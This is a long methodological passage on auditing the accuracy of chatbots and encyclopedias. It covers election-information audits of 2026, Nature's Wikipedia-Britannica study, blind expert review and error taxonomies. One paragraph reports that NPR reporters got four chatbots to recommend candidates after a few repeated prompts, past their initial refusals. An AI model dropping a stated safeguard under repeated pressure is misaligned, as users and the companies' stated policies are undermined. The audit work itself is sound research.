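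For the August 2025 GPT-5 system card, OpenAI also measured errors on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with web search available. The reasoning version of GPT-5 made at least one major factual error in 4.8 percent of its answers, compared with 22.0 percent for the older o3. On SimpleQA without search, the same version of GPT-5 gave a wrong answer about 40 percent of the time. The two tests also differed in access to search and in what counted as an error, so the gap between the GPT-5 figures can't be attributed to the questions alone.

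The 4.8 percent may understate the error rate for reference questions. People also ask ChatGPT to polish emails and plan birthday parties, which gives it fewer chances to get a fact wrong. By the count mentioned earlier, users ask for specific information in 18.3 percent of ChatGPT conversations. If OpenAI's sample had the same proportion, and every error fell on those requests, their error rate would have been 26 percent. This worst case combines two different samples, but it indicates how far a low average can understate the error rate for someone who uses a chatbot only as a reference source. OpenAI's later figures for GPT-6 Astra can't be compared with the 4.8 percent because they come from conversations chosen for their errors.

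### Four ways to ask about an election

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations audited chatbots on roughly the same subject. Their headline figures range from 0 to 90 percent, and most of the spread is easier to understand by looking at the questions and definitions than at the chatbots.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a test of six models by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit that studies extremism and disinformation. The researchers chose ten states, partly because their voting rules had recently changed, were about to change or were before the courts. For each state they wrote 15 questions about voting procedure, with advice from current and former election officials on what voters really ask. Seven of these were the same for every state, on matters such as registration and voting by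 mail, and eight covered the state's own rules. The researchers added five leading questions per state, each built on a false or misleading claim. In June they put every question to each model once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, and collected 2,400 answers.

Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), another non-profit, commissioned a much larger audit from the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy. Gardner (2026) explains in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. By late October they had gathered 151,872 answers about 63 close races. Most of the topics concerned candidates, including who was expected to win, what they proposed and what scandals they faced, and one topic was voting rules.

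Each approach has its own bias. Google's suggestions reflect what people type into a search box, but someone talking to a chatbot may add their county, their circumstances and a follow-up question. An audit that counts every suggestion equally also ignores how many people ask each one. The institute's questions are fuller and closer to a voter's practical worries, but its choice of states fills the test with rules on which an old web page is likely to be wrong. De la Fuente and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against treating the results as typical of the whole country.

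Both audits covered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The institute also covered Grok, DeepSeek and Meta's Muse Spark, while IFPG also covered Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search page. IFPG took its October sample four months after the institute collected its data.

The definitions differ even more. The institute's reviewers called an answer outdated if it presented an earlier election's dates or a superseded law as current. They called it inaccurate if it contradicted the answer key, invented a requirement or treated a conditional outcome as automatic. They called it incomplete if its core was correct but it left out something a voter needed, such as a step required for officials to accept the ballot. IFPG counted answers to voting questions that were outdated or inaccurate "on a stated fact", and separately counted those that could mislead a voter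 into missing a deadline, going on the wrong day or skipping a required step.

Two other audits widen the range of error rates. For *AI and Elections* (2026), States United Democracy Center asked ChatGPT and Google's AI routine questions about topics such as registration, dates and polling places in two rounds. It found factual errors in 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's in late 2025, and none in early 2026, although many answers were still incomplete. Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

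| Reported by | Questions | What counted as a failure | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center | Routine voter questions, second round | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Gardner | All IFPG topics, October | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
| Gardner | Voting logistics, October | Could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting procedure in ten states, English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
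| Gardner | Voting logistics, October | Outdated or inaccurate on a stated fact | 13.9% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Voting procedure in ten states, English | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | 29% |
| Bloomberg Government | Forum AI's election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government | Forum AI's election questions | Failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

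The 12 and 13.9 percent figures are close, which may mean that the two audits confirm each other, but the audits differ so much that the closeness could be luck. The institute's 12 percent and IFPG's 5.9 percent are also too different in meaning to conclude that the institute found twice as many misleading answers. The institute treats every outdated or inaccurate answer as potentially misleading, whereas IFPG counts only answers likely to make someone lose their vote. An answer that omits a required step might count as misleading for IFPG, but the institute classifies it as incomplete and excludes it from the 12 percent.

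Averages over chatbots also depend on how much weight each product gets. On voting questions, IFPG found Claude wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. The institute rated 89 percent of GPT-5.5's English answers accurate and complete, but only 61 percent of Muse Spark's. An average that weights each product equally describes a voter who picks a chatbot at random. Far more people use ChatGPT than Claude, so the typical voter could get much better answers than the 13.9 percent average suggests.

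### How much a few questions matter

The institute's detailed results show how the choice of questions affects the score within a single audit. The institute asked 150 questions about voting procedure, and each drew 12 answers, one for each combination of model and language. About 15 percent of all the answers were outdated or inaccurate, but four questions each drew seven to nine bad answers out of 12. Those four made up under 3 percent of the questions but accounted for at least a tenth of the bad answers. Without them, the overall rate would fall to a little under 14 percent.

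One of the four asked how Arizona voters can fix a ballot whose signature officials cannot verify. Every model except Gemini gave, in at least one language, the old deadline of five business days after the election, which a temporary law had changed to five calendar days for 2024 to 2026. Another asked what an absentee voter in Minnesota has to submit, and models often repeated a witness rule that the state had dropped in 2024. The score would have been better without these two states and worse with more questions about recent amendments. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers ranged by state from 7 percent in Georgia to 28 percent in Ohio.

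A question's wording affects the score as well as its subject. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on a mail ballot, but in 2026 officials can still accept a ballot without them if the signature matches. When a question asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. An auditor who knows the law well is tempted to ask the direct question, which would not occur to a voter who has never heard of the rule.

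The choice of leading questions probably raised the models' scores. The models rejected the false claim in 91 percent of English answers, but they did best on well-known allegations of past fraud, which journalists had already debunked at length. They did worse on vaguer worries. When asked about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six models failed to refute the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues call these results a best case and do not expect them to carry over to new or local rumours. The procedural questions in the same audit, by contrast, were harder than average.

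### What the companies replied

Some of the companies' objections were about the choice of test. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) collects the statements the broadcaster NPR obtained when it reported IFPG's findings alongside its own experiment. NPR's reporters posed as New York voters and pressed five chatbots to say whom to vote for. All five refused at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts.

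OpenAI said that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response "is not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT". That would be a sound objection to an estimate of how often ChatGPT recommends candidates, but NPR was looking for a failure, much as Einbinder did with Britannica. When a company says that its chatbot does not recommend candidates, a single list of recommendations is enough to show that it can.

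Anthropic objected that some safeguards may not have been active in the developer interface, through which IFPG had put some of its questions to Claude. IFPG answered that it had found Claude's answers there comparable to those on the website, but this was an internal check. The institute's figures are open to the same objection, since it reached five of its six models through developer interfaces. Microsoft said that it had improved Copilot's answers to election questions. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic asked to see the underlying data when Forum AI's results came out in May. The institute offers its full data to researchers on request.

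Anthropic also reported that, in a sample from one week in September, people asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 percent of Claude's American conversations. Auditors usually lack this kind of share, the w in the formula, because only the company can count it. The figure doesn't measure how often people ask when registration closes, the question IFPG found Claude answered incorrectly.

If companies published such shares for a few dozen kinds of question, an outside auditor could test the hard and important kinds heavily, report the accuracy for each kind, and weight the results by how often people ask it. Until then, an auditor can publish the separate accuracies and calculate the overall score for two or three plausible mixes of questions. For the imaginary library, the auditor would print both the 90 and the 76 percent, with the shares beside them.

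## Blind review by subject experts

An answer key is enough to grade one-word answers, but an encyclopedia entry or a long chatbot answer makes dozens of claims, and it takes a specialist to judge them. Specialists also have opinions about sources, which can bias their judgments. A chemist who distrusts Wikipedia may read its article on ethanol more suspiciously than Britannica's. Blind review guards against this by not telling reviewers which source a text came from.

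The best-known example is *Nature*'s December 2005 comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. The journal and its critics published enough detail for anyone to redo parts of the analysis.

### How *Nature* ran the comparison

Reporters on the journal's news staff each picked 10 to 15 scientific terms from the field they covered, without looking at either encyclopedia first, according to a message from the journal on Wikipedia's *External peer review/Nature December 2005* page. They then dropped terms that had no entry in Britannica (all of them had one in Wikipedia) and terms whose two entries differed vastly in length. Dropping the terms missing from Britannica favoured it, since a reader who looks up such a term there finds nothing.

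The reporters sent 50 pairs of entries, each to one specialist, without saying which website each text came from. Reviewers looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. They returned 42 usable reviews.

The journal's reporters then turned the comments into counts. Carr (2006), in *Nature’s Flawed Study of Wikipedia’s Quality*, quotes the journal's notes on this step. The reporters ignored some omissions that would matter only to an expert. They also ignored complaints about phrasing unless the phrasing seriously hindered understanding.

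The reviewers found 162 faults in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. The pair of entries with the most faults was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, where the historian Michael Gordin found 19 in Wikipedia and 8 in Britannica. *Nature* found only eight serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, with four in each encyclopedia.

The tie on serious errors is only weak evidence in Wikipedia's favor because it rests on eight errors in total. By the Wilson method, Wikipedia's true share of such errors could be from 22 to 78 percent, so either encyclopedia could have three times as many as the other.

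The article's author, Jim Giles, told Carr that it was journalism and had not gone through the journal's peer review. The article also covered only science, which Carr considers Wikipedia's strongest area. The news site CNET nevertheless ran the headline "Study: Wikipedia as Accurate as Britannica", so the finding was repeated without its limits, much as the 55 percent rule had been.

### Britannica's objections

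In March 2006, Encyclopædia Britannica demanded that Nature retract its article in full. Nature (2006) refused the next day and answered the complaints at greater length after Britannica attacked the article in newspaper advertisements.

Three of the complaints concern the texts that reviewers received, some of which were excerpts. The reviewer of "lipid" saw the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article and faulted it for leaving out saturated fats and the way lipids assemble into membranes. *Nature*, which had used excerpts from both encyclopedias, replied that it had deliberately compared summaries with summaries and had not counted omissions that no summary could be expected to avoid. Still, a reviewer who sees only an introduction can't tell whether a fact is missing or appears later in the article. Using excerpts also distorts the comparison if one encyclopedia's articles lose more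 than the other's when they are cut.

The reporters made other texts by combining articles. For the aldol reaction, they joined passages from two Britannica articles with a linking clause of their own. *Nature* said it combined entries when Britannica's search engine returned two substantial ones, to give the company credit for everything it had on a topic. The journal accepted that the aldol text may have confused the reviewer, but noted that two of the four faults were plain errors of fact. In its messages, the journal mentions merging only Britannica's entries, so the two sources did not get the same treatment. A clumsy join could also lead a reviewer to mistake Britannica's text for the amateur one.

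Britannica also complained that some texts came from its yearbooks and its encyclopedia for students. *Nature* answered that it had set out to compare websites, and that people who search Britannica's site get results from all these publications. The comparison is a reasonable test of what users find, but it is less fair as a test of the Encyclopædia Britannica, whose editors never intended a 1998 yearbook piece on Dolly the sheep to be its entry on the subject.

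Wikipedia's page lists the number of faults in each entry, so we can check how much this mattered. Britannica named ten entries whose text was an excerpt, a splice or from another publication. They account for 31 of Britannica's faults and 32 of Wikipedia's. Without them, Britannica has 92 faults and Wikipedia has 130, which is 41 percent more instead of 32 percent more. Britannica's criticism of the procedure had merit, but excluding these entries changes the result only modestly.

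The company next complained that nobody had checked the reviewers' criticisms. One reviewer marked "Crotone" as a misspelling of an Italian town's name, although the US Board on Geographic Names spells it that way. *Nature* admitted that it had not verified the criticisms, but argued that the reviewers' mistakes would have affected both encyclopedias alike because the reviewers did not know which was which.

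That defence supports the direction of the result but not the counts. The figure of 2.9 faults per entry is not a reliable error rate for Britannica, because some of the faults may not exist. Equal numbers of false alarms in both sources also make the ratio of their fault counts closer to one than it should be.

The dispute over Mendeleev's birth order shows that a reviewer's mistake could count against either encyclopedia. Britannica called him the 17th child, and Gordin said he was the 13th surviving one. The company responded that scholars disagree over whether he was the 13th or the 14th. "17th" is still wrong, as *Nature* pointed out, but the other encyclopedia's "14th child", which Gordin had also marked as an error, may be correct.

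Britannica contested fewer than half of the 123 faults attributed to it. Even if all its objections were correct, subtracting those faults while leaving Wikipedia's 162 unchanged would be unfair, because Wikipedia had no editors making a similar case for each of its entries. In a proper appeal, a second specialist would review the disputed points from both sources without knowing which source made which statement.

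*Nature* wrote that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica, and the company replied that a third more inaccuracies is a large difference. This dispute over the headline doesn't concern the measurements, because both descriptions fit a result of three faults in Britannica for every four in Wikipedia.

A more serious problem emerged when Britannica asked for the full reviews. *Nature* refused, saying the reviewers had written in confidence, and published only the faults it had counted, so outsiders can't see which criticisms the newsroom rejected. In its replies, the journal emphasised that the reviewers were blind, but it didn't say the same of the staff who had prepared the texts and counted the faults. If they knew the source of each text, slight leniency towards one encyclopedia could have changed the difference between the two fault counts even if no reviewer was biased. There is no evidence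 that this happened. An auditor can easily rule it out by having someone who has not seen the labels count the faults in the reviewers' comments.

It is also unclear how well the blinding worked. Several people thought a reader could have recognised the source from the content, according to The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica*. One reviewer asked, "Who wrote this stuff?" *Nature* could have checked by asking reviewers to guess the source. With 42 reviewers, about 21 should be right by chance, and 28 or more correct guesses would be strong evidence that they could tell the sources apart. The auditor should also ask reviewers what they based their guesses on, because a reviewer who finds many errors may assume the worse text is Wikipedia's.

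### Could the gap be chance?

The simplest test treats every fault as an independent event. The difference between the totals is 39, and its standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in it) is about

√(162 + 123) = 16.9.

The difference is therefore 2.3 standard errors, which would arise by luck about twice in a hundred comparisons of equally accurate sources.

But faults are not independent. The Mendeleev entry alone has 11 of the 39 faults. Reagle (2005), in *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, also found that entries with many faults in one encyclopedia tended to have many in the other, with a correlation of 0.574. For example, the reviewer of "Cambrian explosion" listed 11 faults in Wikipedia and 10 in Britannica. Either some topics are harder to write about or some reviewers are stricter.

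A paired test handles both problems. It takes the difference between the two texts within each entry, so that a strict reviewer who marks down both has little effect, and then asks how much those differences vary. If d is the average difference, s the standard deviation of the differences and n the number of entries,

t = d / (s/√n) = 0.93 / (2.88/√42) = 2.09.

| Method | Standard error of the gap per entry | Gap in standard errors |
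|---|---|---|
| Every fault independent | 0.40 | 2.3 |
| Entries as units, pairing ignored | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| Entries as units, paired | 0.44 | 2.1 |

The middle row shows the precision *Nature* would have had if it had sent the two encyclopedias' entries to different reviewers on different topics. Pairing the entries recovered most of the precision lost to clustering.

A gap as large as the one in the bottom row would occur about four times in a hundred if the encyclopedias were equally accurate. The 95 percent interval runs from 0.03 to 1.83 extra faults per Wikipedia entry. Leaving out Mendeleev reduces the gap to 1.8 standard errors, which would occur by chance about eight times in a hundred. Counting entries instead of faults gives Britannica 22 wins, Wikipedia 10 and 10 ties, which is also borderline. Britannica was probably somewhat more accurate on these topics, but the study is too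 small to show by how much. With differences this variable, an auditor would need about 130 pairs to estimate the gap to within half a fault.

Article length makes the fault counts harder to interpret. Wikipedia's editors divided the faults by the number of words in each article and got 5.4 faults per thousand words for Britannica and 3.6 for Wikipedia, which reverses the ranking. But they counted words in the website versions of the articles, not in the texts the reviewers saw, which *Nature* had kept to similar lengths. Their first counts also missed parts of some multi-page Britannica articles. More fundamentally, one editor pointed out that dividing by length makes sense only for errors, because a long article has more room for errors but less excuse for omissions.

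### Several reviewers for one article

*Nature* had only one specialist review each pair of articles, so it couldn't measure how much specialists disagree. A pilot study by Epic, an e-learning company, and the University of Oxford used two or three specialists for each article. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and commissioned the study, announced the results in *Seven years after Nature, pilot study compares Wikipedia favorably to other encyclopedias* (2012).

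The researchers paired Wikipedia articles with articles from Britannica in English, Enciclonet in Spanish, and Mawsoah and the Arab Encyclopaedia in Arabic. The sample of 22 articles covered subjects ranging from the humanities to medicine. Postgraduates at Oxford nominated academics they had worked with. Epic reports that 22 of the 33 nominees agreed to take part, although the report's summary gives 33 as the number recruited.

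In the Epic study, reviewers scored each article on accuracy, references, style and overall judgment rather than counting faults, and added comments. The researchers gave the articles a standard format and removed details that identified the source. Reviewers had to certify that they had not looked for the originals online, because pasting a sentence into a search engine could reveal the source.

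In English and Spanish, Wikipedia scored higher than the other encyclopedias on accuracy, references and overall judgment, with little or no difference on style. In Arabic, the other encyclopedias did better on style, and accuracy was about equal. Wikipedia also scored significantly higher on accuracy in medicine, but not in the other disciplines.

These results are weak evidence about Wikipedia. Comparing five kinds of score for each of three languages and each of four groups of disciplines takes 35 tests, and at the usual 5 percent threshold one or two would look significant even if the encyclopedias were identical. The study warns against generalising from its results.

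Epic's study is more useful as a trial of the method. Even with 22 articles, the team had trouble finding suitable pairs, recruiting reviewers and disguising the texts. Epic doubted that a much larger study would be practical and suggested a series of small ones. Language models remove the problem of finding pairs, since an auditor can request an article on any topic at any length, but they make the text harder to disguise.

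### Blind comparisons of AI and human writing

FutureHouse, a non-profit research laboratory, avoided much of the problem of disguising where a text came from by showing reviewers single statements. Its program WikiCrow finds research papers and uses them to write Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. For a paper published in September 2024, the team generated articles on 240 genes that already had substantial Wikipedia entries. They drew statements at random from the WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles, shuffled them and asked biologists whether the cited source supported each one.

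The biologists found that 13.5 percent of WikiCrow's statements had a citation that did not support them, compared with 24.9 percent of Wikipedia's. Another 3.5 percent of WikiCrow's statements and 13.6 percent of Wikipedia's had no citation. That leaves 83 percent of WikiCrow's statements and 61.5 percent of Wikipedia's with proper support.

This was a good result for an AI system of 2024, but it concerns whether citations support the statements, not whether the statements are true. A Wikipedia sentence can be correct without a citation, and a well-cited sentence can repeat a mistake from the paper. Reviewers who judge statements one at a time also can't see omissions, or that an article is misleading even though every sentence in it is true. *Nature*'s reviewers could catch both problems because they read whole entries.

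Other studies have shown experts whole answers, whose length can reveal their source. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues gave ChatGPT 195 medical questions that doctors had answered on the discussion site Reddit. Health professionals who compared the unlabeled answers preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6 percent of evaluations. The researchers had deleted phrases in which the chatbot identified itself as an AI, but its answers averaged 211 words and the doctors' 52, so reviewers would have needed few examples to notice the pattern. The reviewers rated quality and empathy but did not check each claim, so the result is a poor guide to accuracy.

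Akari Asai and colleagues compared OpenScholar, a system that searches scientific papers before it answers, with stronger human writers. They asked researchers to answer questions about the literature in their own fields, then had experts compare those answers with the system's. The experts preferred OpenScholar running on the model GPT-4o to the human answers in 70 percent of cases, but preferred GPT-4o without the system in only 32 percent, so retrieval evidently made a large difference. OpenScholar's answers were also much longer than the human ones, and the experts liked their broader coverage, though a reader who wants one fact may not.

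Reviewers' overall preference can favor the less accurate source. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a blind test in which professionals from 44 occupations compared working documents, such as reports and slides, made by AI with ones made by experienced people in the same line of work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested, equalling or beating the human in nearly half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported that Claude stood out for layout and formatting, while its own GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. Appearance matters in working documents, but for a reference source, the auditor should collect a separate verdict on accuracy before asking which text the reviewer prefers.

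### Disguising a chatbot's answer

Chatbots often write in a recognisable style. They tend to use headings and bulleted lists, restate the question, cover every side of an issue at similar length and finish with a summary or an offer of further help. Their citations also identify them, since a chatbot may attach a link to each sentence where an encyclopedia has numbered notes.

Regular users notice these habits. Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer showed in 2025 that people who often use chatbots for writing are very good at recognizing AI-written prose. Five such people judged whether a human or an AI had written each of 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. Paraphrasing by another model did not fool them. Specialists who use chatbots in their own work may well be nearly as good at this, so an auditor can't assume that removing the product's name makes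 a review blind.

Some ways of disguising a text's source are nearly harmless. The auditor can put every text in the same typeface, convert all citations to one format, and delete greetings and offers of help. Giving the human authors and the chatbot the same instructions on length and layout before they write also helps, and is better than cutting their texts afterwards. But the audit then measures answers that ordinary users, who give no such instructions, would not have received.

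Heavier editing can change the accuracy that the auditor wants to measure. Shortening an answer may remove a false sentence or a qualification that made another sentence true. If "most adults can take this drug, except in pregnancy" loses its last three words, the reviewer will mark an error that the editor made. Rewriting with a second language model is riskier still, since that model may correct a wrong date or introduce one. *Nature*'s aldol text was an early case in which an auditor's editing was confused with the source's own mistakes.

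An auditor can measure the effect of disguising the texts by randomly assigning some reviewers the originals and others the disguised versions. If the gap between the sources' ratings is about the same in both groups, neither the disguise nor the reviewers' suspicions matter much. If the gap differs, the auditor has to find out why. Comparing the two groups' lists of faults will show whether the editing created new ones. Reviewers should also promise not to put the text into a chatbot, since a model might then end up judging its own answer.

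### Why similarity to Wikipedia does not measure Grokipedia's accuracy

Grokipedia should suit *Nature*'s method, because its fixed articles cover the same topics as Wikipedia's. Much of the early research on it instead used software to compare the two sites' wording. *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?* (Taha Yasseri and Saeedeh Mohammadi, 2025) examined 1,800 pairs of articles and found that Grokipedia's were close to Wikipedia's in meaning and style but usually longer, with fewer references per word. *What Did Elon Change?* (Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis, 2025) found that Grokipedia cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors consider unreliable.

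A common measure of similarity treats each text as a list of how often every word occurs. If a and b are the lists for two articles, their similarity is

(a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b multiplies the counts word by word and adds up the results, and |a| is the square root of a · a. The measure is 1 when the proportions of words are identical and 0 when the texts share no words.

Suppose a 500-word article gives the date of Culloden once, as 1746, and a copy changes it to 1745. The similarity is still at least 0.998, although the copy has the main fact wrong. An accurate article that explains the battle in different words would score much lower. Newer methods compare numerical representations of meaning and handle paraphrase better, but they still rate two sentences that differ only in a date as almost the same.

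A similarity score also doesn't show which text is right when the two differ. If Grokipedia corrects a mistake in Wikipedia, the score falls just as it would if Grokipedia had added one. The findings on sources are more informative, because an article that relies on a conspiracy site is more likely to contain falsehoods, but someone still has to read the article to find out whether it does.

Similarity software can still save specialists time. An auditor can draw a random sample of topics, save both sites' articles on the same day and use the software to separate shared passages from differing ones. Specialists then judge the differing claims without knowing which site each came from. They need to check the shared passages only once, since any error there counts against both sites.

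## Deciding what counts as an error

Two specialists can notice the same flaws in an answer and still report different numbers of errors, because one counts a missing detail as an error and the other doesn't. An audit therefore needs an error taxonomy, a fixed list of error types with rules for assigning each flaw a type and a severity. The auditor should write it before collecting any answers, because anyone who sets the rules after seeing the results can unintentionally favour one source when deciding which flaws are too minor to count.

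The way a study classifies one type of error can change its findings. In 1980 William Tillinghast, a journalism professor, asked people cited in two San Jose newspapers to report errors in the stories. In *Newspaper Errors* (Tillinghast, 1982), he classified 63 percent of the reported errors as subjective, meaning that they concerned judgement, such as what a story had left out or overemphasised. He included misquotations, which made up 10 percent of all the reported errors, in this group. An earlier researcher, Fred Berry, had treated misquotations as objective errors, and under Berry's rule the subjective share falls to 53 percent.

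### Where error ends and editorial choice begins

*Nature*'s reviewers looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements. Factual errors are usually the easiest of the three to settle. When a reviewer disputed the date of one of the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar's university appointments, Encyclopædia Britannica cited his Nobel biography, which anyone can look up. To judge an omission or a misleading statement, a reviewer also has to know whom the entry is for and how long it should be.

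The Haber-Bosch process makes ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. The reviewer of Britannica's entry wrote that it should include the chemical equation, N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃, and *Nature* counted its absence as a fault. Britannica answered that the description in words was clear enough for a general reader. A chemistry student would want the equation, but no reader would learn anything false from the entry. Leaving the equation out was an editorial choice rather than an error, unless the auditor had decided in advance that every entry on a chemical process must have one.

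The entry on the physicist Paul Dirac is a harder case. The reviewer objected that it left out several pieces of his work, including one described as extremely important, and Britannica replied that an 825-word article could explain only the most significant. The two sides had no agreed list of what such an article must contain. An auditor can create one by asking a few specialists beforehand, without showing them either text, what a reader needs to learn from 800 words on Dirac. An omission then counts as an error only if most of them named the missing point.

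A third dispute concerned a statement that was literally true. Britannica's entry on the Nobel Prize said that Carl von Ossietzky, a German pacifist, received the Peace Prize for 1935, but not that the committee made the award a year late, in 1936. The reviewer thought this unclear or misleading, because the later date better explains Hitler's 1937 ban on German participation. Britannica gave the 1936 date in its biography of Ossietzky and thought explaining the delay here would distract the reader. But a reader who sees only this entry may well assume that the committee chose him in 1935.

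Reviewers can judge an omission or misleading statement by whether it would lead an ordinary reader to form a false belief or take a wrong step. By this test, the missing equation is not an error and the missing date is a small one. Applying the test still takes judgement, but reviewers who disagree are at least arguing about the same question.

### Asking the people in the story

Newspaper researchers let the people named in a story decide what was wrong with it. In a 1936 study, Mitchell Charnley clipped 1,000 articles from three local newspapers and asked the people cited in them to look for errors. They found errors in 46 percent, according to *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012). Later researchers used a list of plain facts such as names, ages, addresses and dates. In 1967 Berry added subjective errors, which mislead the reader even though the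 facts are correct.

Scott Maier published the largest American study of this kind in 2005. He sent 4,800 stories from 14 newspapers to people cited in them and got 3,287 back. The respondents found factual errors in 48 percent of the stories and subjective errors in 46.5 percent. Porlezza and Russ-Mohl put the share with either kind at 61 percent, so about a third must have had both. Maier's respondents also rated the severity of each error from 1 (minor) to 7 (major).

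| Type of error | Kind | Share of US stories | Average severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential information missing | Subjective | 27.9% | 3.0 |
| Quotes distorted | Subjective | 21.3% | 2.9 |
| Misquoted | Factual | 21.0% | 3.0 |
| Story sensationalised | Subjective | 18.3% | 3.2 |
| Numbers wrong | Factual | 12.9% | 2.8 |
| Misspelling | Factual | 10.0% | 1.9 |
| Name wrong | Factual | 3.4% | 3.1 |
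| Address wrong | Factual | 1.7% | 3.3 |

Wrong addresses were the rarest error in the table but had the highest severity, perhaps because they can send a reader to the wrong place. Misspellings were six times as common and bothered people least. An auditor should therefore record severity separately from type, and define it by what could happen to someone who relied on the statement. An audit that counted only hard facts would miss about half of the complaints, and subjective errors were as severe on average as factual ones, at 2.8.

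Tillinghast's study shows the problem with counting subjective errors. He took 200 of the complaints to the reporters who had written the stories. They disputed 54 percent of the alleged objective errors and 95 percent of the subjective ones, and Tillinghast concluded that much of what people call error is a difference of opinion. But the reporters were not neutral either. Those over 35 accepted 40 percent of the complaints against them, while younger reporters accepted 14 percent. Unless the older reporters had made more mistakes, some of the younger ones were refusing to admit theirs.

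In a later study, Maier counted only factual errors and assumed that the people cited in news stories were right. Those people reported 2,615 errors in 1,220 stories, and the newspapers had published corrections for 23 of those stories, according to Slate. Even if half of those 1,220 stories were actually accurate, the newspapers corrected fewer than one flawed story in 25, so a publisher's own corrections can't replace an audit.

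People also differ in which errors they think are worth reporting. When Porlezza and colleagues repeated Maier's American survey in Switzerland, the people cited in news stories found factual errors in 60 percent of them, compared with 48 percent in the United States, but rated the errors as less severe (2.5 against 2.8). The researchers suggest that Swiss sources may be less willing to overlook a mistake. That would explain both differences, since people who report minor mistakes will report more errors and rate them as less severe on average.

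### What the broadcasters counted

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC used a similar approach for their 2025 audit of chatbots. As in Charnley's study, the judges had a stake in the text, because they were journalists who often worked for the organisation whose reporting the chatbot had cited. Twenty-two broadcasters, working in 14 languages, put 30 common questions based on real audience searches to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked for answers drawn from their own stories where possible. Some broadcasters added local questions. The 271 journalists judged the answers without seeing the chatbots' names.

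They rated each answer on five criteria:

- accuracy, including the accuracy of direct quotations
- sourcing, meaning whether the sources given support the claims
- the separation of opinion from fact
- editorialisation, meaning opinions that the chatbot adds and the cited source does not contain
- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough information to understand the answer

The journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Of the 2,709 answers to the common questions, 45 percent had a significant issue on at least one criterion. Adding the answers with only lesser issues raises the figure to 81 percent, so the result depends heavily on where the journalists drew the line between "some" and "significant".

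Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 percent of answers, followed by accuracy at 20 percent and context at 14 percent. Of the 45 percent of answers with a significant issue, more than half (25 percent of all answers) therefore had no significant inaccuracy, only some other kind of fault. For example, an answer with no direct source counted as having a significant sourcing issue even if everything in it was true.

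Mixing sourcing with truth also affects the ranking of the chatbots. The last column below is calculated from the counts in the study's appendix and leaves out the separate question about quotations.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

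Gemini was by far the worst of the four chatbots overall, but it had the fewest significant factual errors. It did badly on quotations, and when quotation errors count as accuracy issues, each chatbot has significant accuracy issues in 18 to 22 percent of its answers. Gemini also produced 483 of the 848 answers with significant sourcing issues. Excluding it lowers the share of answers with such issues from 31 to 18 percent.

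The 45 percent figure is still quoted. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), for example, gives it alongside the sourcing figure. Readers who see the 45 percent alone may mistake it for a rate of falsehood.

### The Toolkit's list

The five criteria are too broad to show a developer what to fix, so the broadcasters sorted the faults they found into 38 types. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) defines and illustrates each type. Fourteen types concern sourcing, eight concern facts and four concern quotations. The rest cover context, opinion, editorialisation and general behaviour such as tone.

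Several of the Toolkit's types refine *Nature*'s three. Under omissions, for example, the Toolkit describes an answer in which ChatGPT stated that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events that researchers analysed in 2024. The answer left out the cited source's explanation that only 29 of the events had enough data to judge. Unlike the missing equation, this omission reverses the meaning, because a reader would conclude that climate change worsened about one event in nine, when the finding was 25 out of 29.

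Other examples are closer to the disputes over Britannica. ChatGPT said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", where the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". The Spanish broadcaster RTVE considered the difference very relevant, and the Toolkit lists it as a failure to represent the source faithfully. Another reviewer might accept it as a fair paraphrase.

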